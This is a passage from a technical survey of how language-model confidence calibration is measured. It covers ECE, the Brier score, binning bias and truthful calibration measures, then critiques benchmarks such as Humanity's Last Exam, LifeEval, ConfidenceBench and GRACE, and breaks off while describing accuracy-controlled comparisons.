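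Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between groups and, unlike AUROC, does not depend on whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who achieves the highest possible resolution by reporting 0 for every event that happens and 1 for every event that does not. If model A swapped its two confidence values, giving 0.3 to the answers it usually gets right and 0.9 to the others, its resolution would still be 0.09, but its AUROC would fall from 0.81 to 0.19. The swap would also raise the Brier score, because the reliability term would rise from 0 to 0.36.

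### Expected calibration error

ECE keeps only the gap between confidence and accuracy. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, describe the usual procedure. The evaluator sorts the answers into intervals of confidence, or bins, as for a reliability diagram. ECE is the average of the absolute gaps between each bin's accuracy *a*ₖ and its average confidence *p*ₖ, weighted by the bin's share *w*ₖ of the answers:

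ECE = Σ *w*ₖ |*a*ₖ − *p*ₖ|

If each distinct confidence value has its own bin, models A and B have an ECE of 0, C has 0.15, and D has ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.20. An ECE of 0.15 means that C's confidence is off by 15 percentage points, whereas its Brier score of 0.1825 is hard to interpret without its accuracy.

ECE does this by leaving out discrimination. It ranks B (0) far above D (0.20), although B's confidence is useless for finding errors. The Brier score ranks D (0.20) above B (0.24).

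Some evaluators square the gaps before averaging and take the square root at the end. This root-mean-square version is the square root of Murphy's reliability term, so it is 0.15 for C and 0.22 for D. It is never lower than the ordinary ECE, and it is higher whenever the gaps differ in size. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) chose it in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* because it gives more weight to extremely miscalibrated confidences, which tend to do the most harm in use. Mucsányi and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for applications where the worst case matters. It is 0.30 for D. In practice, the largest gap often comes from a bin with few answers, so it may be mostly due to chance.

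Published ECE values are comparable only if they use the same version of the metric, and even the number of bins can differ between papers. Mucsányi and colleagues call ten the usual number, while Roelofs and colleagues call 15 the most popular.

### Bins and sample size

Using too few or too many bins distorts the ECE. With too few, errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a model might give 50 answers a confidence of 0.7 and get 45 right, then give another 50 a confidence of 0.9 and get 35 right. With separate bins, its ECE is 0.20. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the ECE is 0.

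With too many bins, each bin contains few answers, so its accuracy differs from the long-run value by chance. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, these differences add up instead of cancelling. For example, if Model A's long-run accuracies are exactly 0.9 and 0.3, it is perfectly calibrated, but its expected ECE on 100 new questions, again with 50 in each group, is about 0.04. Spreading the same 100 answers over more groups would raise the expected ECE further.

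Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they could calculate. They gave the models confidence values distributed like those of real image classifiers, then compared the true error with the measured ECE over many random samples. For one perfectly calibrated model, they drew a million samples of 200 answers, and the ECE measured with 15 equal-width bins was systematically well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least reliable for the models that developers most want to identify.

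In the simulations, bins with equal numbers of answers gave less bias than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. Roelofs and colleagues therefore propose an estimator that starts with two equally filled bins and keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. If a model's true accuracy never falls as its confidence rises, a fall between bins is a sign that the bins have become too small. The researchers also used the estimators to choose among three methods for correcting the confidence of ten image classifiers. Using the new estimator, they picked the best method for seven classifiers, compared with three using standard ECE. They had to estimate which method was truly best by fitting smooth curves to the data.

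*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves a compatible result for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. The bias disappears in large samples only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. The paper cites a recommendation to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of answers. Using the cube root itself gives about ten bins for 1,000 answers and six for 200.

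Stated confidence makes binning harder because models use so few distinct values. In *Rescaling confidence*, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differed by up to about 13% (in relative terms) between using 10 bins and using 20. So many answers are at 95 and 100 that a small shift in a bin's edge can move a large share of the data into another bin. A simple remedy is to give each distinct value its own group, as with the invented models, although accuracy will then be very noisy for rarely used values.

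Sample size also affects how much ECE varies from one test to the next. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) repeatedly drew random subsets from 771 sentences in WinoBias, a test for gender bias, and computed a language model's ECE on each. The results varied much more among subsets of 50 than among subsets of 500. Part of that difference is an artefact of the method, because two random subsets of 500 from a pool of 771 share about two-thirds of their sentences, but an ECE from 50 answers is still a rough estimate.

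Murphy's terms have a similar bias. If A is perfectly calibrated in the long run, its expected reliability term on 100 new questions is about 0.003 instead of 0. Chance differences between groups also make resolution look higher than it is. Siegert describes a correction by Ferro and Fricker that subtracts an estimate of the noise from both terms. In 100 simulated tests with 250 forecasts each, the correction changed the average bias of the reliability term from +0.0032 to −0.0012, and the remaining bias is small enough to be chance. However, the corrected terms can be negative, which makes no sense for squared distances. When bins contain a mixture of confidence values, the three terms also no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

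Researchers have tried to avoid bins. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces them with a classifier trained to predict, for each confidence value, whether the true accuracy is above or below it. The estimate is wrong only where the classifier is wrong about the direction, and those mistakes have little effect where the true gap is small. Vieira splits the Brier score into three terms that need no groups. The first compares the averages of confidence and outcome, the second compares their spreads, and the third measures how far their correlation falls short of perfect. However, these terms do not isolate calibration. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its spread term is 0.036 rather than 0 because its confidences vary less than its outcomes.

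Language model research has begun to use the better estimators. For example, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the estimator from Roelofs and colleagues for all its calibration results.

### The constant forecaster

Better estimators do not help with a model like B, whose true calibration error is zero. Any developer can produce the same result using only the model's overall accuracy on similar questions, without any information about individual answers. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that people could use this method to win competitions and benchmarks.

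Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, measured a widely used image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images and then used that figure as its confidence for each of 40,000 other images. For comparison, they applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single fitted number.

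| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.654 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.568 |
| Constant | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.447 |

The constant method is the worst by both proper scores, though a reader who saw only accuracy and ECE would conclude that it was by far the best. Its proper scores are somewhat worse than the loss of information about correctness alone would justify, because Chidambaram and Ge computed them from the probabilities of all 1,000 image classes, and the constant method also discards the original model's probabilities for the classes it ranked below the first. AUROC would also reveal the problem, since it is 0.5 for any constant.

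Chidambaram and Ge found that influential papers, including two early studies of calibration in language models, had reported little besides accuracy and ECE. They recommend that new work always report a proper score alongside ECE, but they do not dispute the earlier papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

This weakness can lower a model's ECE without anyone intending it. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. A model that always reports 100% confidence and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of only 0.03, although its confidence gives no warning of any of its errors.

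### Truthful calibration measures

A forecaster who always gives the same probability can get a lower ECE than one who reports the exact probability of every event. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and the constant forecast is 0.5.

Suppose there are 1,000 events and ECE uses a separate group for each distinct value. The truthful forecaster's reports are all different, so each group contains one event and has an observed frequency of 0 or 1. A report between 1/3 and 2/3 is at least 1/3 away from both, so the truthful forecaster's ECE is at least 1/3, and on average it is about 0.48. The constant forecaster has a single group of 1,000 events, about half of which happen, and an expected ECE of about 0.013. A forecaster who always said 0.52, which is slightly wrong, would also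 score far better than the truthful forecaster.

Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With ten bins of equal width, the truthful reports fall into four bins, and the forecaster's expected ECE drops to about 0.025. That is still twice the constant forecaster's figure, because chance errors in four bins add up to more than the chance error in one. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with *m* bins the truthful forecaster's error can be larger by a factor of about √*m*.

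When a forecaster replaces all reports with their average, positive and negative gaps that used to count separately can cancel, so the total cannot rise. Hartline, Hu and Wu prove that this holds for every set of outcomes, under ECE and all other calibration measures known before theirs.

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) gave the first formal definition of truthfulness for calibration measures in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*. A measure is truthful if, whatever the true probabilities are, a forecaster who knows them gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. Truthfulness alone is not enough, since a measure that gave every forecaster an error of 0 would be truthful. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore also require the measure to be complete, meaning that the error of correct probabilities shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and sound, meaning that the error of wrong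 probabilities does not.

ECE and proper scores are both sound, but only ECE is complete and only proper scores are truthful. The Brier score, a proper score, is not complete because a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.5 to each toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.25, however many tosses there are.

Haghtalab and colleagues studied forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast, which allows a more elaborate form of cheating. In their example, events come in threes: a fair coin toss, an event that never happens, and an event that always happens. The cheat forecasts 0.5 for the toss. If the coin comes up 1, the cheat also forecasts 0.5 for the event that never happens. If it comes up 0, the cheat forecasts 0.5 for the event that always happens. Half of the events with a forecast of 0.5 then happen, so the calibration error is 0. An honest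 forecaster has a small error because the coin tosses rarely split evenly.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound measure can be perfectly truthful in this step-by-step setting, although they also construct measures that come extremely close. This problem does not normally arise in evaluations of language models. The model answers all the questions without learning which answers were right, so it cannot adjust later confidences to make up for earlier errors.

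### The averaged two-bin calibration error

For forecasts made all at once, Hartline, Hu and Wu found a measure that is perfectly truthful, complete and sound. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. To compute it, pick a threshold *q* between 0 and 1 and divide the answers into those with confidence below *q* and those with confidence of at least *q*. In each of the two bins, add up the differences *p* − *c* and square the total. Then add the two squares and divide by *n*². ATB is the average result over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

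ATB = average over *q* of (1/*n*²) × [(Σ (*p* − *c*) for *p* < *q*)² + (Σ (*p* − *c*) for *p* ≥ *q*)²]

For model D, any threshold up to 0.6 leaves all 100 answers in one bin. Their confidences add up to 80, and 60 of the answers are right, so the difference is 20 and its square is 400. A threshold between 0.6 and 1 separates the two groups, whose differences are 15 and 5, and the squares add up to 250. ATB is therefore (0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 250) / 10,000 = 0.034. C has an ATB of 0.0225, and A and B both have 0.

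The proof that ATB is truthful uses the fact that the variances of independent events add. For an honest forecaster, each difference *p* − *c* averages zero and has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected square of a bin's total is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the answers in that bin. Adding the two bins gives the sum over all answers, so an honest forecaster's expected error is the same wherever the threshold falls. Forecasters therefore gain nothing by reporting different numbers to change how the answers are divided. A dishonest report leaves this sum unchanged and adds the square of its bias in each bin, which can only raise the expected error.

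Ordinary binned ECE is not truthful, even with squared gaps, because it divides each bin's total by the number of answers in the bin. Four bins therefore produce about four times as much noise as one, and a forecaster gains by merging them. Hartline, Hu and Wu show that squared ECE becomes truthful if every bin holds the same number of answers, with ties broken at random, because the division then affects all bins equally.

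Another advantage of ATB is that small changes in confidence change the score only slightly, whereas plain ECE can jump. If model B's 100 confidences of 0.6 each moved by a different tiny amount, every answer would form its own group, and B's ECE would go from 0 to 0.48. With fixed bins, the score jumps only when a confidence crosses a bin's edge, but the confidences that language models state often lie exactly on an edge.

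### Truthful measures for multiple-choice answers

ATB applies to events that either happen or do not. Lu and colleagues extended the approach to questions with several options, where a model assigns a probability to each. Evaluators usually consider only the option with the highest probability and treat that probability as the model's confidence. A truthful measure such as ATB is no longer truthful when applied to these confidences, because the model also chooses which option to rank first.

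For example, an option with a 0.5 chance of being right contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the noise, while an option with a 0.2 chance contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A measure that uses only the chosen option and its confidence can therefore give a lower expected error to a forecaster who picks the worse option. To correct this, Lu and colleagues propose adding the share of wrong answers, divided by *n*. An option with probability *q* of being right then contributes *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*) = 1 − *q*², which always falls as *q* rises. The better option now contributes 0.75 and the worse one 0.96. The added term is never more than 1/*n*, so it hardly affects the result in a large test.

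Lu and colleagues also tested whether truthful measures rank real models more consistently. They trained nine image classifiers, saved many versions of each during training, and applied temperature scaling to all of them. They compared the versions' calibration errors with their classification errors. Under the standard measure, changing only the number of bins, for example from 5 to 2,000, could reverse the relationship between the two. Under the truthful measures, versions with fewer classification errors also had lower calibration errors, whatever the number of bins.

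The theory behind this result covers models that are already close to calibrated, as these models were after temperature scaling. Lu and colleagues warn that it may not apply to language models, whose confidence can be poorly calibrated after the later stages of training. No comparable test on language models has yet shown that their rankings become more stable.

### Calibrated forecasts without information

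Truthful measures remove the incentive to misreport one's beliefs, but they do little to reward a forecaster for having informative beliefs. In the example with true probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the truthful forecaster has an expected ATB of 0.00024 on 1,000 events, and the forecaster who always says 0.5 has 0.00025. The truthful forecaster now has the lower error, but both values are close to zero, and chance could easily reverse their order in any single test. Both shrink towards zero as the number of events grows, because completeness requires the error to vanish for every calibrated forecaster, including one who always gives the average.

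A slight miscalibration is enough to give an informed forecaster a worse expected ATB than an uninformed one. If the first forecaster's probabilities were all 0.01 too high, their expected ATB would rise to about 0.00033, which is worse than the constant forecaster's. Their Brier score would be 0.241, still clearly better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 0.5.

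## Benchmarks that ask models to state their confidence

Benchmarks that include closed models mostly rely on stated confidence. Four such benchmarks each use a different score and different material: expert exam questions, a small private quiz, predictions of age at death, and a trivia tournament.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which cover more than a hundred subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) presents the benchmark as a successor to tests on which models already scored above 90%. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest have a short, exact answer. The prompt asks the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, checks the answer against the key and extracts the confidence.

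HLE's calibration error is the root-mean-square (RMS) version of ECE, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging. *AssertBench* (2025) includes code for what appears to be the same calculation. The code sorts the answers by confidence and puts 50 in each bin, instead of using bins of equal width. With bins of 50, a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would still get an error of about 7% by chance. Models' errors on HLE are so large that this chance error makes little difference.

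The table shows the original 2025 results and some from 18 February 2026. The later results come from Scale AI, which created HLE with the Center for AI Safety, and appear in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Results | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 2.7 | 89 |
| Grok 2 | 2025 | 3.0 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 4.1 | 84 |
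| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2025 | 4.6 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2025 | 6.6 | 82 |
| o1 | 2025 | 8.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 2025 | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 2025 | 13.4 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 24.4 | 67 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 2026 | 31.6 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 34.4 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2026 | 45.9 | 50 |

Accuracy has risen further since February. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, and Scale Labs lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53.2% on a version called HLE Diamond. The calibration errors in the table predate both models.

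Some of the fall in calibration error follows from higher accuracy. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, which is 97% at GPT-4o's accuracy and 54% at Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But calibration error can differ widely between models with similar accuracy. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the official leaderboard, listed five models in August 2025 with accuracies between 18% and 22% and calibration errors ranging from 34% to 72%.

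How an evaluator handles missing confidences can greatly affect the measured calibration error. HLE's grading instructions require o3-mini to enter 100% if a response states no confidence. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 9% of the questions. If an evaluator counted refusals as wrong answers with 100% confidence, a model that refused 9% of the questions, was perfectly calibrated on the rest, and never stated 100% would have a calibration error of about 30% (the square root of 0.09).

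Mistakes in the answer key also distort the result. Phan and colleagues audited samples of the questions and estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of the public set and about 18% of a subset on biology, chemistry and health. Not every disagreement means the key is wrong, but if 15% of the keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly and with full confidence would get a calibration error of 15%. *HLE-Verified* (2026) provides a corrected version of the benchmark and measures how such flaws bias its accuracy and calibration figures.

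Phan and colleagues interpret a high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, the confident invention of false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two extreme cases in which one occurs without the other. A model that always answered wrongly with 0% confidence would hallucinate every time but have no calibration error, while one that always answered correctly with 0% confidence would never hallucinate but have a calibration error of 100%.

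### OpenAI's o3 on hard and easy questions

When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, its calibration error on HLE was less than half that of its predecessor, o1. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether o3 really was better at judging its answers. They also tested it on GSM8K, simple math word problems that all the models could solve almost perfectly.

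| Model | HLE accuracy (%) | HLE confidence (%) | HLE error (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K confidence (%) | GSM8K error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 96.7 | 84 | 24 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 96.9 | 99 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 96.2 | 100 | 4 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 96.4 | 100 | 4 |

As a baseline, Han and colleagues replaced each model's stated confidence on HLE with a random number from 0 to 100. This gave o3 an error of 36%, only slightly worse than the 34% from its own confidence. For the other three models, stated confidence gave a much higher error than random numbers did. o3 spread its confidence almost evenly over the range, and a plot showed no strong relationship between its confidence and its accuracy. Its lower error therefore came mainly from stating lower numbers, which helps any model on a test where most answers are wrong.

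On GSM8K, o3's low stated confidences left it underconfident by about 13 points. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence score, o3 gave no explanation, but it stopped stating confidences below 50%, and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9% with almost no change in accuracy. o1 and o3-mini stated 100% confidence for nearly every answer, so their calibration error of 4% is just the share of questions they got wrong.

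The calibration error of o3 is lower than that of o4-mini on HLE but higher on GSM8K.

The published HLE calibration errors are probably only accurate to within a few points. Like ECE, an RMS calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but o1 has a gap of 85 points and a published error of 83%. The figures for o3-mini and o4-mini have the same problem. Either the averages and the errors come from slightly different sets of answers, or the calculation leaves some answers out.

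### The hard-easy effect

Between GSM8K and HLE, o3's accuracy fell by 76 points but its average confidence fell by only 29. o1's accuracy fell by 88 points and its average confidence by 7. When confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, a model tends to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

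A model can show this effect without being overconfident in general. The invented model B was perfectly calibrated with a confidence of 0.6 on all 100 answers. Suppose 50 of its questions were easy and 50 were hard, and it got 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones right. Because its confidence was the same for both kinds, it would appear overconfident by 0.3 if tested only on the hard questions and underconfident by 0.3 if tested only on the easy ones.

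In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) favour a similar explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so stays closer to its usual level than accuracy does. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan beforehand, and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. For multiple-choice questions, they asked the model for a short explanation, an answer and a probability for every option, and told it that the probability should honestly reflect its belief. The main measures were expected calibration error (ECE) and the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

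Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap varied widely with the questions. GPT-4o averaged 86% confidence on a set of law-school logic puzzles and got 36% right, while on a set of science questions it averaged 92% confidence and got 97% right. Every model except the smallest was underconfident on the science questions and on a reading test. o3 was again among the most cautious, with 76% confidence and 98% accuracy on the reading test.

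Difficulty depends on the model as well as the questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of the same logic puzzles right, with an average confidence of 98%. The puzzle results cover only 86 of the original 230 questions, because Michael and colleagues kept those for which all 11 models gave a usable response.

Selecting questions that models get wrong can make those models look more overconfident. HLE excluded exact-answer questions that any of its test models got right, and multiple-choice questions that more than one got right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 candidate questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 200 wrong. If only those 200 enter the benchmark, the model will look overconfident by about 80 points. This applies most directly to the models HLE used as filters, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It affects later models only to the extent that they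 find the same questions difficult.

### LifeEval

In most question sets, hard and easy questions also differ in subject and format. Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each of its 808 questions gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

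Official US life tables make it possible to calculate the actual probability. For a person who has reached age *a*, a guess of *g* years and a margin of *r* years, it is

P(success) = Σ *S*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, for *i* from *g* − *r* to *g* + *r*

where *S*ᵢ is the probability of surviving from age *a* to age *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the probability of dying at age *i* after reaching it. The highest probability that any guess could achieve shows how easy the question is. An evaluator can therefore compare each stated confidence with a known probability, without having to average over many right and wrong answers.

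With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but their predictions had only a 10% chance of success. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 81% and the actual chance was 92%. The models lowered their confidence for the harder questions, but not by enough.

Michael and colleagues calculated the slope of a line relating each model's overconfidence to question difficulty. A slope of 0 means the model's confidence fully adjusts to difficulty. A model that makes good guesses but states the same confidence for every question has a slope of about 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%. The average slope was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models.

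Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning, and it found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. The hard-easy effect remained after they removed all suspect responses, but this left only 35 to 45 questions for each of these three models. o3's slope was 0.41 on its remaining questions and 0.19 on the full set.

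### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions kept private so that they do not end up in training data. The questions are divided equally among spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models are prompted to give an answer from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, and the instructions define 25 as a random guess among the four options. Fifteen models answered all the questions three times.

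The ranking uses the Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 after rounding. Claude was slightly ahead before rounding, but the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, so it is safer to call the models tied on this measure. Gemini was more accurate (83% against 76%). Claude had a lower ECE than Gemini (0.069 against 0.086), but GPT-5 at its standard setting had the lowest of any model, at 0.067.

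This ranking, like any by Brier score, mixes calibration and discrimination with accuracy. The uncertainty term is 0.143 for Gemini and 0.182 for Claude, so Claude's confidence had to be considerably more informative than Gemini's for their total scores to match.

The same problem affects the benchmark's "calibrated-random baseline". A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. One was Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 0.191 with 67% accuracy. If it had stated 67% for every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall but scored 0.220, even further behind the baseline, so the confidence it actually stated was useful. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidence was not useful, because it scored 0.367 and would have scored 0.247 with a constant confidence equal to its accuracy. Most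 of its stated values were either close to 25% or above 80%.

The better models were underconfident on the questions about unknowable facts, although models are usually overconfident on hard material. They stated about 25% confidence, as the prompt suggested for guesses, but were right more often than that. Some of the options may have been easier to guess than intended. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 28% of these questions right. Overall, the volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, close to those of the best models, and the volunteer's ECE was 0.053, lower than any model's.

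ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat refusals very differently from HLE. They replace each one with a random answer and a confidence of 25%, which is calibrated on average. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, on 18.7% of questions, and most refusals across the benchmark were on word recall, largely because models declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

### GRACE

GRACE compares models with people on trivia questions whose clues become gradually easier. On a question whose answer was Van Gogh's self-portraits, GPT-4o answered "Rodin statues" after an early clue and lost five points, while a human team waited for more clues and won ten. A good player has to know the answer and judge when they know enough to risk interrupting.

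*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) contains 243 commissioned questions with a total of 1,236 sentences of clues. The writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses and were told to keep it from finding the answer until near the end, so these questions are also deliberately difficult for models. Seventeen experienced human teams and three models played 93 matches, producing 1,749 data points on when teams answered, whether they were right and how confident they were. The models interrupted when their token probabilities passed a threshold that the researchers had set using earlier, easier questions.

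GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave more wrong answers and fewer right ones than most human teams. Accuracy alone did not explain this. In a separate survey of 15 players, people were usually more than 50% likely to interrupt when their current guess was right, while the models were less than 45% likely to do so. The models were also generally more likely than people to interrupt with a wrong guess. Some of the difference may be because the models used a fixed threshold, while human players could adapt to the harder questions during the match.

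Sung and colleagues also scored six models with a measure called CalScore, using both token probabilities and stated confidence. For stated confidence, the prompt requested a guess and a probability from 0 to 1 after each clue, with no explanation. At clue *t*, let *c*ₜ be the model's confidence, and let *g*ₜ be 1 if its guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. The weight 1 − *h*ₜ is meant to be the share of human teams that have not yet answered correctly. The score for a question is

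CalScore = 1 − *r*( average over *t* of (1 − *h*ₜ)*g*ₜ*c*ₜ )

The function *r* rescales the average from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], and lower scores are better. Confident errors count most when few people know the answer, because users are then least likely to notice them.

CalScore does not measure calibration as defined here. A model gets a perfect score of 0 only if it is right with full confidence at every clue, before any human team has answered. The score also rewards exaggeration. If a guess has a 70% chance of being right and no team has answered, a confidence of 0.7 contributes 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.28 to the average, while a confidence of 1 contributes 0.40. For a guess that is more likely wrong than right, a confidence of 0 scores best.

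GPT-4 had the best CalScore based on stated confidence, at 0.588 (lower is better). GPT-4o was close behind at 0.604 and had a better Brier score and ECE than GPT-4. The other four models scored between 0.719 and 0.881. All six scored worse than a model that always stated a confidence of 0, which would have scored 0.5.

All six models scored worse with the human adjustment than without it, which Sung and colleagues take as evidence that models are poorly calibrated compared with people. But the adjustment would also worsen the score of a model that was always right and fully confident, because answers it gave after human teams had answered would count for less. The data on interruptions are better evidence for comparing models with people.

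### What a perfect score requires

The four scores set different standards, as the conditions for a perfect result show.

| Benchmark | Score | Condition for a perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | RMS calibration error | Average confidence equals accuracy in every bin |
| ConfidenceBench | Brier score | 100% confidence in every right answer and 0% in every wrong one |
| LifeEval | Slope against difficulty | Confidence changes as much as the chance of success |
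| GRACE | CalScore | Right with 100% confidence at every clue, before any human team |

A model that always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy would get an almost perfect calibration score on HLE, but its slope on LifeEval would be about 1. Unlike AUROC, none of the four scores isolates discrimination.

Across these benchmarks, models often state too much confidence on hard questions, and a model's calibration on one set of questions may be a poor guide to its calibration on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had 34% accuracy and an RMS calibration error of 46% on HLE. On ConfidenceBench, it had 76% accuracy and an ECE of 7%, and was slightly underconfident in all four categories. The different formulas can explain only part of this gap, because with the same bins an ECE of 7% limits the RMS error to about 26%. The rest must come from differences in the questions, the prompts or the treatment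 of missing answers.

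## Comparing the calibration of models with different accuracy

The more accurate of two models tends to get a better expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score, even if both express confidence in the same way. A better score therefore does not prove that a model is better at judging its own answers. This matters most for reasoning models, which are usually more accurate than the models researchers compare them with.

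### How accuracy changes the scores

The invented model C gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and gets 80% right. Suppose another model, E, also gives every answer 0.95 but gets only 60% right. C has an ECE of 0.15 and a Brier score of 0.1825, while E has an ECE of 0.35 and a Brier score of 0.3625. C looks much better calibrated, even though both models assign confidence in the same way.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, trace this effect to the formulas. For a model with accuracy *a* that gives every answer the same confidence *q*,

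ECE = |*a* − *q*|

Brier = *a*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *a*)*q*² = *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*)

If a model gives every answer the same confidence, *q* = 0.95, its Brier score is 0.9025 − 0.9*a*, where *a* is its accuracy. Each 10-point gain in accuracy therefore lowers the Brier score by 0.09. It also lowers expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10, until accuracy reaches 95%.

Real models vary their confidence, so Yang and colleagues also consider two models that differ only in how often they are right. Both have the same spread of confidence on right answers, with an average of *μ*₁, and the same spread on wrong answers, with an average of *μ*₀. Their Brier scores then lie on a straight line, which slopes downwards with accuracy if wrong answers cost more on average than right ones. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE is simply average confidence minus accuracy:

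ECE = *aμ*₁ + (1 − *a*)*μ*₀ − *a* = *μ*₀ − *a*(1 − *μ*₁ + *μ*₀)

A model whose confidence averages 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.31 if its accuracy is 60% and 0.13 if its accuracy is 80%.

AUROC does not have this problem, because it compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. Grimbly checked this by randomly discarding right answers to English questions until accuracy matched that in African languages. The gap in AUROC between the languages hardly changed.

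Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of open-weight models on five sets of questions. Some pairs differed in size, such as Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and others were the same model with more or less reasoning. Across the 40 combinations of pair and question set, the difference in accuracy had a correlation of −0.670 with the difference in ECE (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). The larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's. We can't conclude from this correlation alone that higher accuracy caused the lower ECE, since models that answer more questions correctly might also be better at judging their answers.

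### Accuracy-controlled evaluation

Yang and colleagues therefore propose ACE (Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation), which compares two models in three ways.

The shared-outcome comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the models have equal accuracy on what remains. In the paper's data, this kept a median of 78% of the questions and never less than 55%.

Reweighting keeps all the questions but changes how much each answer counts. If the stronger model has accuracy *a*ₛ and the weaker one *a*ᵥ, the stronger model's answers get these weights:

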